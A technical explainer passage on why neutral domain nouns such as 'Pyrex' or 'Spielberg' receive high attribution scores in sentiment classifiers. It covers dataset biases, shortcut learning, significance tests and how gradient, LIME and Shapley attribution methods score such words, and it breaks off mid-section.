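# Why neutral domain nouns score high in explanations of sentiment classifiers

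## Neutral nouns among a sentiment classifier's most influential words

A sentiment classifier labels a text positive or negative, and sometimes neutral. The text is usually a review of a film, restaurant or product, and the label represents the writer's opinion of the thing reviewed. An explanation method scores each word by how much it contributed to the label. Words of praise and blame often get the highest scores, as they should, but nouns that express no opinion also score high, sometimes above them.

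Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, fitted a simple classifier to sentences from film reviews and looked at the words with large weights. "Enjoyable" and "masterpiece" counted towards a positive label, as expected, but so did "Spielberg", the director's surname. "Seagal", the name of an actor in martial-arts films, counted more strongly towards a negative label than "failure" did.

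Reviews of kitchen goods are a more extreme case. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, a neural language model, on 80,000 Amazon kitchen reviews and ranked the vocabulary by importance to its predictions. "Utensils", "thermometer" and "Cuisinart" topped the list, and "Pyrex" came fifth. Neutral nouns do not always rank highest, since the same ranking for a classifier of film-review sentences began with "terrific", "impeccable" and "exhilarating".

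A neutral word expresses no sentiment by itself. The main kind is the domain noun, a noun or name that indicates what a text is about, such as "Spielberg", "Pyrex" or "thermometer". "Bought" and "arrived", also high on the kitchen list, are neutral words but not nouns. A neutral word near the top of an explanation may result from a mistake in the data, the model or the explanation method, and each kind of mistake needs a different repair.

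### From words to a verdict

The simplest classifier of this kind is a logistic regression on a bag of words. "Bag of words" means that the model receives only the number of times each word occurs, without the order. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, set out the calculation. Each feature, here each word $i$ in the vocabulary, has a weight $w_i$, which is positive if the word counts towards a positive label and negative if it counts against one. The classifier multiplies each weight by the word's count $x_i$, sums the products and adds a constant $b$, the bias:

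$$z = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$$

The result can be any number, so a further step squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1, where it can serve as a probability:

$$P(\text{positive}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Above 0.5 the verdict is positive.

In an example with invented numbers, a classifier for the text "a dull Spielberg film" has a weight of −1.0 for "dull", +1.3 for "Spielberg", and zero for the other words and the bias. Then $z$ is 0.3 and the probability is 0.57, so the classifier classifies the text as positive because "Spielberg" outweighs "dull", the only opinion in the text. If a surname with zero weight replaces "Spielberg", $z$ falls to −1.0, the probability falls to 0.27, and the classification becomes negative.

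Training adjusts the weights until the predicted probabilities fit the labels on the training texts as well as they can. This procedure doesn't separate opinion from subject matter, so if a director's name helps to predict the labels, the name gets a weight.

A fine-tuned transformer such as BERT works differently. It processes the words in context, builds a numerical summary of the whole text and applies a final layer, much like the regression above, to that summary. Training adjusts the entire network, and no word has a fixed weight. A prompted language model can classify sentiment without being trained for it. In February 2026 *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro classify product reviews with a short instruction to answer only "positive" or "negative".

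*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared fine-tuned models, BERT and its relatives, with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four benchmarks, two of them film-review sentiment. The fine-tuned models were competitive and often better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. On a related task, recognising emotions in app reviews, the best of the newer prompted models clearly beat every fine-tuned model in *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews* (2026). But even the fastest prompted model there took at least 46 times as long per sentence, which is a good reason to keep a small classifier for a large volume of reviews.

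### Weights, scores and what they are worth

An attribution score is the number an explanation method assigns to a word for its contribution to one prediction. For the bag-of-words classifier, the natural score is the word's weight times its count in the text. The weight of "Spielberg" is +1.3 in every text, but its score is zero in a review that never mentions him and +2.6 in a review that names him twice.

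BERT has no such weight for each word, so explanation methods estimate each word's contribution one text at a time. Producing a global list like the one for kitchen reviews requires averaging those scores over many texts. Wang and Sridhar's team noticed that words with only a few occurrences could get very high average scores by chance, so they lowered the scores of rare words.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish between faithful explanations, which report what the model used, and plausible ones, which convince people, and argue that the two should be kept separate. A list headed by a neutral noun such as "Pyrex" is implausible, but it may be a faithful account of a classifier that relies on brand names. A list of "excellent" and "terrible" for the same classifier would satisfy most readers and hide its reliance on brand names. *Enhancing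 Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) similarly warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations from language models can obscure spurious correlations.

Finding a word surprising is therefore not evidence against the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve any human judgement, because a person who could tell by looking what the model had used would not need the explanation. They also do not expect any method to be perfectly faithful, and prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

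### Association and dependence

A word has a word-label association in a dataset if a label occurs more or less often among texts with the word than it does overall. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, write the condition as $P(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P(Y=y)$, where $Y$ is the label and $A$ is the attribute, here the presence of the word. Measuring this association doesn't require a classifier. For example, if half of all film reviews are positive but 80% of those that mention Spielberg are, the name is associated with the positive label.

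The other fact, dependence, is about the model. It is the change in a classifier's output when someone changes only the word in question, such as the fall from 0.57 to 0.27 in the invented example.

A model may not depend on a feature even if that feature is strongly associated with a label in its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on the same collection of sentence pairs to classify whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. They found ten surface features with strong label associations and then edited each feature out of sample texts. BERT's predictions depended on nine of the ten features, and RoBERTa's depended on six. Neither model depended on one feature that multiplied the odds of its label by ten in the data.

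Ravuru and Srivastava ran the same check on film-review sentiment with BERT, and none of the 13 features they could test changed the predictions appreciably. This result is of limited use for nouns like "Pyrex" because they describe the features as sentiment words. Their edits also had to preserve the meaning, so presumably one word of praise often replaced another.

Newer models also depend on names. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, wrote sentences whose correct label stays the same whatever name fills the gap, then inserted the names of politicians, countries and companies. Changing only the name systematically shifted predictions across sixteen prompted language models and a range of tasks, including sentiment.

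A shortcut is a feature that a model uses because it predicted the label in training, even though it is irrelevant to the task. "Spielberg" is a common example. A shortcut can also be a whole category of words. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) added a sentence to restaurant and business reviews saying that the reviewer wrote them in some country or city, and they used countries more often at high ratings. When they reversed this pattern at test time, BERT's accuracy at predicting the star rating fell from 65% to 38%. None of the test names had occurred in training, so the model had learned to use the category rather than particular names.

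### Three causes of a high score

The most familiar cause is that the data associate the word with a label and the model learned to use that association. Zhou and colleagues deliberately created such an association with the word "honestly". They removed it from the Yelp reviews, then reinserted it so that it appeared in none of the one-star reviews, half of the three-star ones and all of the five-star ones, with the other ratings in between. BERT reached 63% accuracy on test reviews with the same pattern and 36% on reviews with the pattern reversed. Few real nouns can have an association that strong, but the experiment leaves little doubt that the model learned it from the data. When this is the cause, a high score is faithful. The remaining task is to decide whether the dependence does harm and, if so, to change the training data or the model.

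A word can also matter through its combination with other words. "Cold" is negative when it describes a burger but positive when it describes a beer. Neither noun expresses an opinion, but a classifier that ignored them would have to guess whether "cold" was praise or criticism. Wang and Culotta give a similar example with "joke", which is positive in a remark about someone who tells funny jokes but negative when the film itself is the joke. A plain bag-of-words model cannot represent such combinations unless its designer adds them as features, but a transformer can learn them. The problem is then the format of the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that heat-maps, which colour each word by its score, are based on the assumption that the parts of a text contribute independently. When "cold" and "beer" work as a pair, the method has to divide the credit between them, so the classifier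 appears to treat "beer" as positive in itself. Masking "beer" in the training data would make such a classifier worse, so it is better to leave the model unchanged and show the whole phrase in the explanation.

The remaining cause is the explanation method itself. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained two BERT-type classifiers on meaningless strings of twenty tokens, such as random mixtures of full stops and commas, with random labels. There was nothing to learn, and the classifiers performed at chance level. The top attribution scores nevertheless fell into regular patterns. One basic gradient method strongly favoured the first position in the string. Integrated Gradients, a more elaborate method, spread its top scores more evenly over positions but favoured full stops over commas. The patterns varied with the random seed used in training, so they come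 partly from the networks. But the methods also gave different results for the same network, so at least some of them must add a bias of their own. Kamp and colleagues did not test brand names, but their experiment shows that some word will score highest even when no word carries any information. If "Pyrex" ranks high because of the method, retraining the classifier will not help, and the method or its settings need to change.

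Replacing the word in many texts helps to tell the causes apart. If the classifier learned the word as a shortcut, the output should move the same way in most texts. If the word acts in combination with other words, the size and even the direction of the change will vary with those words. If the score came from the explanation method, the output will hardly move.

A single text provides much less evidence of why a neutral noun scores high. Wang, Sridhar and colleagues report that their classifier labelled a negative review of a container for keeping bread fresh as positive when "loaf" replaced "bread". The prediction clearly depended on the noun, but this could be because of how the word appeared in the training data or because of the words around it. The odd phrasing of "keep loaf fresh" could also have affected the model on its own. Several of these causes can contribute to one score.

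### The order of work

Someone who finds a neutral noun at the top of an explanation is better off starting with the easiest checks and leaving changes to the model until late in the process.

1. Check the data. Compare the share of positive labels among training texts that contain the word with the share overall, and note how many such texts there are. Jurafsky and Martin warn that a feature which happens to occur in only one class gets a very high weight, so a handful of reviews can be enough. With a prompted model the training text is usually out of reach, and a labelled sample of one's own reviews can show only whether the association exists there.

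2. Read the score for what it is. Find out which method produced it, whether it describes one prediction or an average over many, and what baseline the method used, that is, the input with which it compared the actual text.

3. Test the model. Replace the word with comparable ones and record how far the output moves. Include texts from the minority group, where the word's usual association points to the wrong label, such as negative reviews that mention Spielberg.

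4. Judge the dependence. Some nouns that look neutral do bear on the verdict: Wang and Culotta note that "typo" is a negative word in reviews of Kindle books, though the general sentiment lexicons they used leave it out.

5. Act only if the dependence is a fault. A word that predicts the label helps on the texts where its association holds, so removing it can cost accuracy there.

6. Report the word together with what the test found. A bar chart with "Pyrex" at the top and no comment invites people to conclude that the classifier takes the brand name for praise.

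## How a neutral noun comes to predict the label

Most neutral nouns that predict the label do so because of the things under review. People who praise a good film also name its director, actors and characters, so those names become associated with positive reviews. Wang and Culotta attribute the weight of "Spielberg" to the positive reviews that many of his films received.

Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*, found 406 films with more than one review in a widely used benchmark of 2,000 film reviews. For 249 of these films (61%), all the reviews had the same label. If labels had nothing to do with the film, two reviews of one film would agree half the time and three reviews only a quarter of the time, so 61% is well above chance. In the standard random splits, the training set contained a review of the same film with the same label for about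 half of the test reviews. A classifier could do well on such a test by memorising character names and plot terms.

In response, Maas and colleagues built a dataset of 50,000 reviews from the film site IMDB, with at most 30 reviews of any film and different films for training and testing. The notes that accompany the data, *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, explain that the number of reviews per film is capped because reviews of the same film tend to have correlated ratings. Separating the films makes a character's name of little use at test time, since few characters appear in more than one film. A director's name can still help, because some of Spielberg's films can be in the training set and others in the test set.

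### Pooling, selection and chance

Pooling reviews of different kinds of goods has a similar effect on a larger scale. If most glassware buyers are pleased and most appliance buyers are not, any word that shows a review is about glassware will predict a positive label in the combined data, even if no brand is better than its rivals.

Reviewers also choose what to mention. In *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 to tag the topics of reviews in several standard datasets. Reviews that mentioned food on Yelp, music on IMDB or style in Amazon shoe reviews were heavily skewed towards positive labels, while shoe reviews that mentioned size were more often negative. Buyers probably bring up size mainly when the shoes don't fit. If so, the association comes from what reviewers choose to mention and depends little on the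 quality of particular shoes.

It is often hard to tell why a neutral noun predicts the label. *Empath* (2016), which presents a tool for counting topics in text, found that the topics of politics and philosophy had 1.4 times the odds of appearing in positive film reviews, and suggested that this might reflect the reviewers' interests. But films about politics may also be better on average, and the counts are consistent with both explanations.

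The people who assemble a dataset make selections too. Maas and colleagues kept only reviews with a score of at most 4 or at least 7 out of 10. If a film's reviews have scores of 5, 6 and 7, only those with a 7 are kept, so all its reviews in the dataset are positive and its characters' names predict the positive label. Wang and Culotta kept only Kindle sentences containing words that were predictive in a first classifier. If a neutral word was among them, sentences with that word passed the filter while many others did not. This makes the word more common in the data but doesn't change the share of sentences with the word that are labeled positive.

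*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) deliberately selected restaurant reviews so that a mention of ambiance predicted the label perfectly in the training set, without changing the text of any review. The 4,038 training reviews either mention ambiance and are positive or don't mention it and are negative. The test set includes 4,279 counterexamples.

Rare words can become associated with a label by chance. In *Less Learn Shortcut*, Du, Yan and colleagues (2022) studied a Chinese dataset of question pairs labeled by whether the two questions mean the same thing. They called a word biased if it occurred at least three times and at least 80% of its examples had the same label, and 27% of the 58,230 words qualified. A word with three occurrences qualifies if all three have the same label, which would happen a quarter of the time if the labels were assigned by coin flip. Similarly,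 among 1,000 neutral words that each occur in ten reviews of a balanced sentiment dataset, about 21 will have nine or ten reviews with the same label by chance alone.

The smallest samples are the examples in a prompt. Zhou, Xu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 eight labelled shoe reviews. The four that mentioned size were negative, and the other four were positive. For reviews that mentioned size, the model leaned slightly towards negative labels with these examples, but slightly towards positive labels with balanced ones. Prompts mostly had smaller effects than fine-tuning, but a skewed prompt is easy to write by accident, since four examples on one topic all share a label one time in eight if the labels are random.

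### "Pyrex" in a pooled dataset

An example with invented numbers shows how pooling works. A dataset has 10,000 reviews, half about glassware and half about appliances. The glassware reviews are 70% positive and the appliance reviews 30%. "Pyrex" occurs in 10% of both the positive and the negative glassware reviews, and never in the appliance reviews.

| Reviews | Positive | Negative | Share positive |
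|---|---|---|---|
| Glassware, with "Pyrex" | 350 | 150 | 70% |
| Glassware, without "Pyrex" | 3,150 | 1,350 | 70% |
| Appliances | 1,500 | 3,500 | 30% |
| All | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |

The word has a clear association with the positive label:

$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{Pyrex}) = \frac{350}{500} = 0.70, \qquad P(\text{positive}) = 0.50$$

Within glassware, however, 70% of reviews are positive whether or not they contain "Pyrex". The word therefore predicts the label only because it indicates the product group.

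A logistic regression whose only input is the presence of "Pyrex" cannot see the product group. It has a bias $b$ and a weight $w$, which are enough to match the share of positive labels exactly both in reviews with the word and in those without it. The log-odds, the natural logarithm of positive reviews divided by negative ones, give the two values:

$$b = \ln\frac{4650}{4850} \approx -0.04, \qquad b + w = \ln\frac{350}{150} \approx 0.85$$

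The weight $w$ is therefore about 0.89. If the regression also has an input for the product group, that input gets a weight of about 1.69 and the weight of "Pyrex" drops to zero. A bag-of-words classifier has no such input, but words like "casserole" and "motor" carry much of the same information. With those words in the model, the weight of "Pyrex" will usually be between zero and 0.89.

### A test for chance

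Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, give a simple test of whether an association is larger than luck would produce. For a word with $n$ occurrences, $\hat{p}$ is the observed share with a given label and $p_0$ is the share to expect if the word had no association, which is 0.5 in a balanced set of positive and negative reviews. The test statistic is

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

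The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation, so $z$ is the number of such deviations between the observed share and the expected one. For "Pyrex", $z$ is 0.20 divided by 0.0224, or about 8.9.

The threshold has to allow for the number of words tested. At an ordinary one-sided 1% level the threshold is 2.3, and about 200 words in a vocabulary of 20,000 would pass it by chance. Gardner and colleagues apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 1% by the number of words. For 20,000 words this raises the threshold to about 4.9, which "Pyrex" easily passes, and keeps the probability of even one false positive at or below 1%.

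Solving the formula for $\hat{p}$ gives the share that a word needs in order to pass:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{z}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

A word in 500 reviews passes if more than about 61% of them are positive. A word in 24 reviews passes only if all of them are positive, and a word in fewer than 24 can't pass. Ranking words only by their share of positive reviews would put words that occur in a single positive review at the top. Common words can also pass the test with small deviations from the expected share. When Gardner and colleagues applied it to a large dataset of sentence pairs, "for" and "to" had the highest $z$ for one of the labels.

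The formula treats each occurrence of a word as an independent draw, but reviews of one film tend to agree. A character's name that occurs in 30 positive reviews of a single film has a $z$ of 5.5 and passes the test, although the evidence concerns only one film. Counting reviews is also safer than counting occurrences, because a writer who repeats "Pyrex" five times has still given only one verdict. The test cannot separate "Pyrex" from "excellent", but this is not a problem for Gardner and colleagues, who regard every single-word association as spurious.

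### Why more reviews do not remove the association

Gardner and colleagues also propose a model of how biased collection creates an association. It starts from an ideal pool in which a word occurs equally often in positive and negative texts. A collector draws texts from the pool and keeps them, except that a negative text with the word goes back with probability $r$, and the collector draws again. For each positive text with the word that enters the dataset, on average $1-r$ negative ones do. The share of positive labels among texts with the word is therefore

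$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{word}) = \frac{1}{1 + (1 - r)} = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

With no rejection the share is 0.5, and it rises to 1 as $r$ rises to 1. A share of 0.70, as for "Pyrex", corresponds to an $r$ of 4/7. From 350 positive and 350 negative reviews with the word, the collector would discard 200 negative ones, leaving 350 positive and 150 negative. Nobody discarded any reviews in the pooled dataset. Gardner and colleagues offer the model as an approximation to the outcome of many kinds of bias, and don't claim that real collectors behave like this.

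The formula does not include the number of reviews, so collecting more reduces only the random variation around the share. The variance is $(1-r)/((2-r)^2 n)$. (*Competency Problems* prints it with the fraction squared, apparently by mistake.) For "Pyrex", the standard deviation is about 0.02 with 500 mentions and 0.006 with 5,000, while the expected share remains 0.70. If the same shop supplied more or fewer reviews in the same proportions, the results would be as follows.

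| Reviews in the dataset | Reviews with "Pyrex" | Share positive | $z$ | Weight of the word alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 70% | 2.8 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 70% | 8.9 | 0.89 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 70% | 28.3 | 0.89 |

In the smallest dataset the association is just as strong, but the test doesn't detect it. Gardner and colleagues also saw this in real data, where a random sample of about a quarter of their sentence pairs had far fewer words above the threshold than the full set. By contrast, when an association arose by chance, the word's share drifts back towards 50% as reviews accumulate. Checking a new batch of reviews from the same source is therefore a good way to find out whether a rare noun's association was due to chance.

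Reviews from a different source can weaken a lasting association. Gardner and colleagues argue that adding annotators helps if their biases are unrelated, because they then tend to cancel out, but not if all the annotators share the same biases. By the same reasoning, reviews from a shop whose customers dislike its glassware would pull the share for "Pyrex" back towards 50%.

### Why training keeps the association

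Training reduces the loss, a measure of how badly the predicted probabilities fit the labels. For most classifiers, the loss on one review is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. On the pooled dataset, a model that ignores every word predicts 0.5 for each review, which gives a loss of 0.693. Giving "Pyrex" a weight of 0.89 lowers the average loss on the 500 reviews that contain the word to 0.611 and hardly changes the loss on the others.

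The gain holds for new reviews with the same mix of products. Wang and Culotta point out that accuracy on a random test sample often doesn't drop, because the test data contain the same associations. When the mix changes, the same weight can make predictions worse. In a shop where only 30% of glassware reviews are positive, it would raise the loss on "Pyrex" reviews to 0.95, which is worse than ignoring the word.

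A real classifier may learn to use "Pyrex" even though it also has the opinion words to work with. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) supports this with evidence from other tasks, such as recognising birds in photographs. Models with standard training relied on shortcuts even when another feature determined the label perfectly and the shortcut predicted it less well. The paper attributes this to training that favours large margins, where the margin is the distance by which a model's output falls on the correct side of the boundary. The loss $-\ln p$ never quite reaches zero, so a push from "Pyrex" in the right direction still lowers it a little, even on a review that the model already classifies correctly.

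#### Frequent words

Common words also gain weight faster. In the first training step of a logistic regression whose weights start at zero, each positive review containing a word raises that word's weight by the same amount, and each negative one lowers it by that amount. "Pyrex" appears in 350 positive reviews and 150 negative ones, so it gets a net 200 increases. A word that appears in only five reviews, all positive, gets five. The first step therefore moves the weight of "Pyrex" 40 times as far, even though a larger share of the rare word's reviews are positive.

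Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, use a measure that combines frequency and association in this way. For a word $w$ and label $y$, local mutual information is

$$\text{LMI}(w, y) = p(w, y) \cdot \log \frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}$$

The local mutual information of "Pyrex", calculated from review counts, is about 34 times that of the five-review word. Du, Manjunatha and colleagues found that BERT-type models for language inference and fact checking picked up words with high local mutual information very early in training. They also found that the word with the highest Integrated Gradients attribution score was among the top 5% by local mutual information in 25% of the inference examples and 11% of the fact-checking ones. But the top 5% are mostly function words and punctuation, which make up much of any sentence,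 so part of this overlap would occur by chance.

Du, Yan and colleagues made a fairer comparison, between their biased words and random words from the same question pairs. They used LIME, which explains a prediction by approximating the classifier around it with a simpler model. On two of their three test sets, biased words were among the four highest-scoring words about 80% of the time, far more often than the random words. They also changed the order of the training examples. The loss fell faster when the examples with biased words came first and more slowly when they came last, so these examples seem to be easier to learn. Neither experiment used reviews, but both studied single words with a skewed share of labels.

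Even weak associations can affect a model's predictions. Gardner and colleagues gave sentence-pair classifiers a single word as input and compared words with high and low $z$. A model trained on the large dataset gave the associated label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-$z$ words. The difference was 2 points for a model trained on about a hundredth as much data. Single words are unusual inputs, as they concede, and a model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

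#### Single words against combinations

A single word is also easier to learn than a combination. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved this for a small two-layer neural network in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. The true label is the exclusive-or of two features, so it is positive when they differ and negative when they match. Neither feature predicts the label alone, much as "cold" doesn't without "beer" or "burger". A third feature is irrelevant to the true rule but agrees with the label in most examples.

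The network learned the third feature first, and exponentially fast. Once it classified most examples correctly by a wide margin, those examples changed the weights little, and the true rule remained suppressed. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) reviews related work on gradient starvation, where learning one predictive feature inhibits learning another. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and zero on the minority group, where they disagree. This happens even with enough data to learn the true rule if the shortcut were absent.

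The proof requires the minority group to shrink towards nothing as the number of features grows. "Pyrex" is far from meeting that condition, since 30% of its reviews are negative. For shortcuts of constant strength, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule but retains the shortcut. This outcome seems more likely for a brand name in a large set of reviews, with the classifier learning which opinion words are positive or negative but keeping some weight on the brand.

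#### Weight shared among related words

Regularisation adds a penalty on large weights to the loss to prevent overfitting, and this affects which words get the weight. The ridge penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. If "Pyrex" and "borosilicate" always occurred together and the best total weight for the pair were 0.8, placing it all on one word would give a sum of 0.64, while placing 0.4 on each would give 0.32. Ridge therefore splits the weight. The lasso penalty uses absolute values, which add up to 0.8 either way, so splitting the weight does not lower the penalty.

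*lassopack* (2019), a guide to regression software, says that ridge tends to give correlated variables similar coefficients, whereas lasso typically selects one from each group. *Least angle and $\ell_1$ penalized regression* (2008) explains that strictly convex penalties, such as ridge's, have this grouping effect and that lasso's does not. With ridge, many glassware words can have modest weights that add up to a strong preference for glassware. With lasso, one noun may top the list while equally predictive nouns have zero weight, and a slightly different sample could have put another noun there.

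A neural network can also extend an association learned from some words to others that it represents similarly. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that, after training on shoe reviews, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, had similar internal representations for words on the same topic, such as the colours "teal" and "maroon".

To measure the result, they took the difference in accuracy between reviews with and without a topic, separately for positive and negative reviews, and subtracted the figure for negative reviews from the figure for positive ones. A value above zero means the classifier leans towards positive when the topic is present. For music in the IMDB reviews, the value was 12.1 points. Masking the ten words most closely tied to music in the training data reduced it only to 8.3, so most of the lean did not depend on those words. These figures are weaker evidence of dependence than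 replacing the words would be, because they compare different reviews rather than edited copies of the same ones, and negative reviews that discuss music may simply be harder to classify.

### Contests between two perfect cues

A set of experiments from August 2026 examined which cue a language model learns when two predict the label equally well. In one, researchers trained a model to separate Spanish computer code from English prose. Both language and the presence of code matched the label in every training example, so the model could have learned to use either. When the researchers tested it on Spanish prose and English code, where the two features point to opposite labels, the model mostly classified by language.

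They ran such contests for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, each pair in both combinations, mainly on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. Giving each feature a single strength score, much like a chess rating, predicted the results well. When they estimated the scores without a given pair, the difference between its two features' scores still predicted the winner 92% of the time for fine-tuned models and 97% of the time for linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations. The strongest features included ones that run through the whole passage, such as its language or the replacement of letters by digits, while whether the passage contained lies was among the weakest. When two features were nearly equal in strength, about 40% of the fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave the same answer to almost everything.

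The 37 features did not include positive versus negative opinion. Topic appeared only as medical versus ordinary subjects, and in the other contests both classes drew on the same pool of topics. Some features resembled a domain noun, such as the mention of a particular city or the word "walnut" inserted once. Inserted marks of this kind often influenced fine-tuned models more than their effect on the model's activations would suggest. The contest closest to sentiment was between mood (happy or sad) and wording (confident or hedged). The model learned mood when confident passages were happy, and confidence when they were sad, so a fixed strength for each feature doesn't explain all the results.

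In real data, a noun rarely predicts the label perfectly. The researchers found that counterexamples help the model learn the intended feature, and that the number of counterexamples mattered more than their share of the data. If this holds for reviews, the 150 negative reviews out of 500 that mention "Pyrex" would do more to correct the classifier than 15 out of 50, although the share is the same.

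In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) test topic against sentiment more directly. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, on data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0 to 2. On reviews with the opposite pattern, it was less accurate than a model trained without the association. Llama 3 can already recognise praise and complaint before any fine-tuning, but it still learned to use the topic. However, to make the association easier to learn, Wichers and colleagues had added tags to each prompt that listed the subjects of the review.

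## What an attribution score for such a word measures

The regression trained on "Pyrex" alone has a weight of 0.89 for the word. The word's attribution score also depends on what the method compares the text with and how it divides credit among words that act together. A weight of 0.89 can therefore produce a score of 0.89 or zero, and one common method can give "Pyrex" a score of 0.42 in a model where its weight is zero.

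### Methods based on gradients

The gradient of the output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly. Gradient times input multiplies this rate by the input's value:

$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the score of input $i$ and $f$ is the model's output. For the bag-of-words classifier, the gradient of the log-odds is the word's weight, so the score is again weight times count. BERT represents each word by an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers. The formula gives one product for each number, and the word's score is the sum of these products.

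A word can matter and still have a gradient near zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit for the rise. A sentiment classifier's probability $p$ also flattens out as it approaches 1. The gradient of the probability with respect to "Pyrex" is $0.89\,p(1-p)$, which gives a score of 0.19 when $p$ is 0.70 but less than 0.01 if words of praise raise $p$ to 0.99. Taking the gradient of the log-odds instead avoids the problem in a regression, but a deep network can also flatten out in its inner layers.

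Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients as a remedy. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and averages the gradients along the way:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 g_i(\alpha)\, d\alpha$$

Here $g_i(\alpha)$ is the gradient with respect to input $i$ at the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. A program approximates the integral with gradients at 20 to 300 points, so it is worth checking that the scores add up to roughly this difference.

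*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* includes an example with a neutral name. In a classifier trained to predict what type of answer a question calls for, integrated gradients singled out "charles" as a trigger for yes/no questions. The paper calls this an undesirable correlation. It probably is one, but the paper doesn't report what happens when another name replaces "charles", so the score is the only evidence.

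### Methods that remove words

LIME and Shapley values need only the classifier's outputs for copies of the text with words missing. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out how LIME works. For each of 5,000 copies, it draws at random how many distinct words to delete and which ones, then deletes every occurrence of them. On average, about half of the distinct words disappear. LIME then fits a linear regression that predicts the classifier's output $y_i$ for each copy from the words that remain:

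$$\min_\beta \sum_i \pi_i \Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_j \beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2$$

The value $z_{ij}$ is 1 if copy $i$ still contains word $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\pi_i$ gives more influence to copies with fewer deletions. The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the word's score. (The software adds a small ridge penalty, which makes little difference at the default settings.)

A setting called the bandwidth controls how quickly $\pi_i$ falls as more words are removed. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it. In one of their examples, the neutral word "came" had a negative score at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. The default is 0.25. The sign of a neutral noun's LIME score may be meaningless if the score is fairly small.

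The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. For text, the players are the $d$ words, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the words in the set $S$ are present:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all the words. The formula is equivalent to adding the words one at a time, recording how much the output changes when word $i$ is added, and averaging that change over all possible orders. An exact calculation for $d$ words needs $2^d$ outputs, so software such as KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of them.

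*Explaining Sentiment Analysis*, an example in the documentation of the software package shapiq, applies this to the sentence "I really loved this amazing film". The classifier is a DistilBERT model trained on IMDB reviews, and a mask token replaces each missing word. The full sentence scores 0.472 more than the fully masked one. Of this difference, "amazing" gets 0.156, "loved" 0.147 and "really" 0.137, while the pronoun "I" gets 0.043 and the domain noun "film" only 0.008.

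### One weight, several baselines

On a linear model these methods nearly coincide. Take a classifier with log-odds $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, where $x_i$ is 1 if the text contains word $i$ and 0 otherwise. The gradient is $w_i$ at every point, so the integral in integrated gradients is simply $w_i$. In the Shapley calculation, word $i$ moves the output by the same amount no matter which words are already present, so averaging over orders changes nothing. Both methods give

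$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - x'_i)$$

which is the word's weight times its distance from the baseline. Gradient times input is the special case with a baseline of zero. LIME also recovers the weight: Mardaoui and Garreau prove that a model that only checks whether one word is present gets a coefficient of 1 for that word and 0 for all others, and that explanations add up when models do.

The baseline can also be a set of texts. Averaging the scores over the set turns $x'_i$ into the share of baseline texts that contain the word. The scores below are for a review that mentions "Pyrex", where the weight is 0.889 before rounding.

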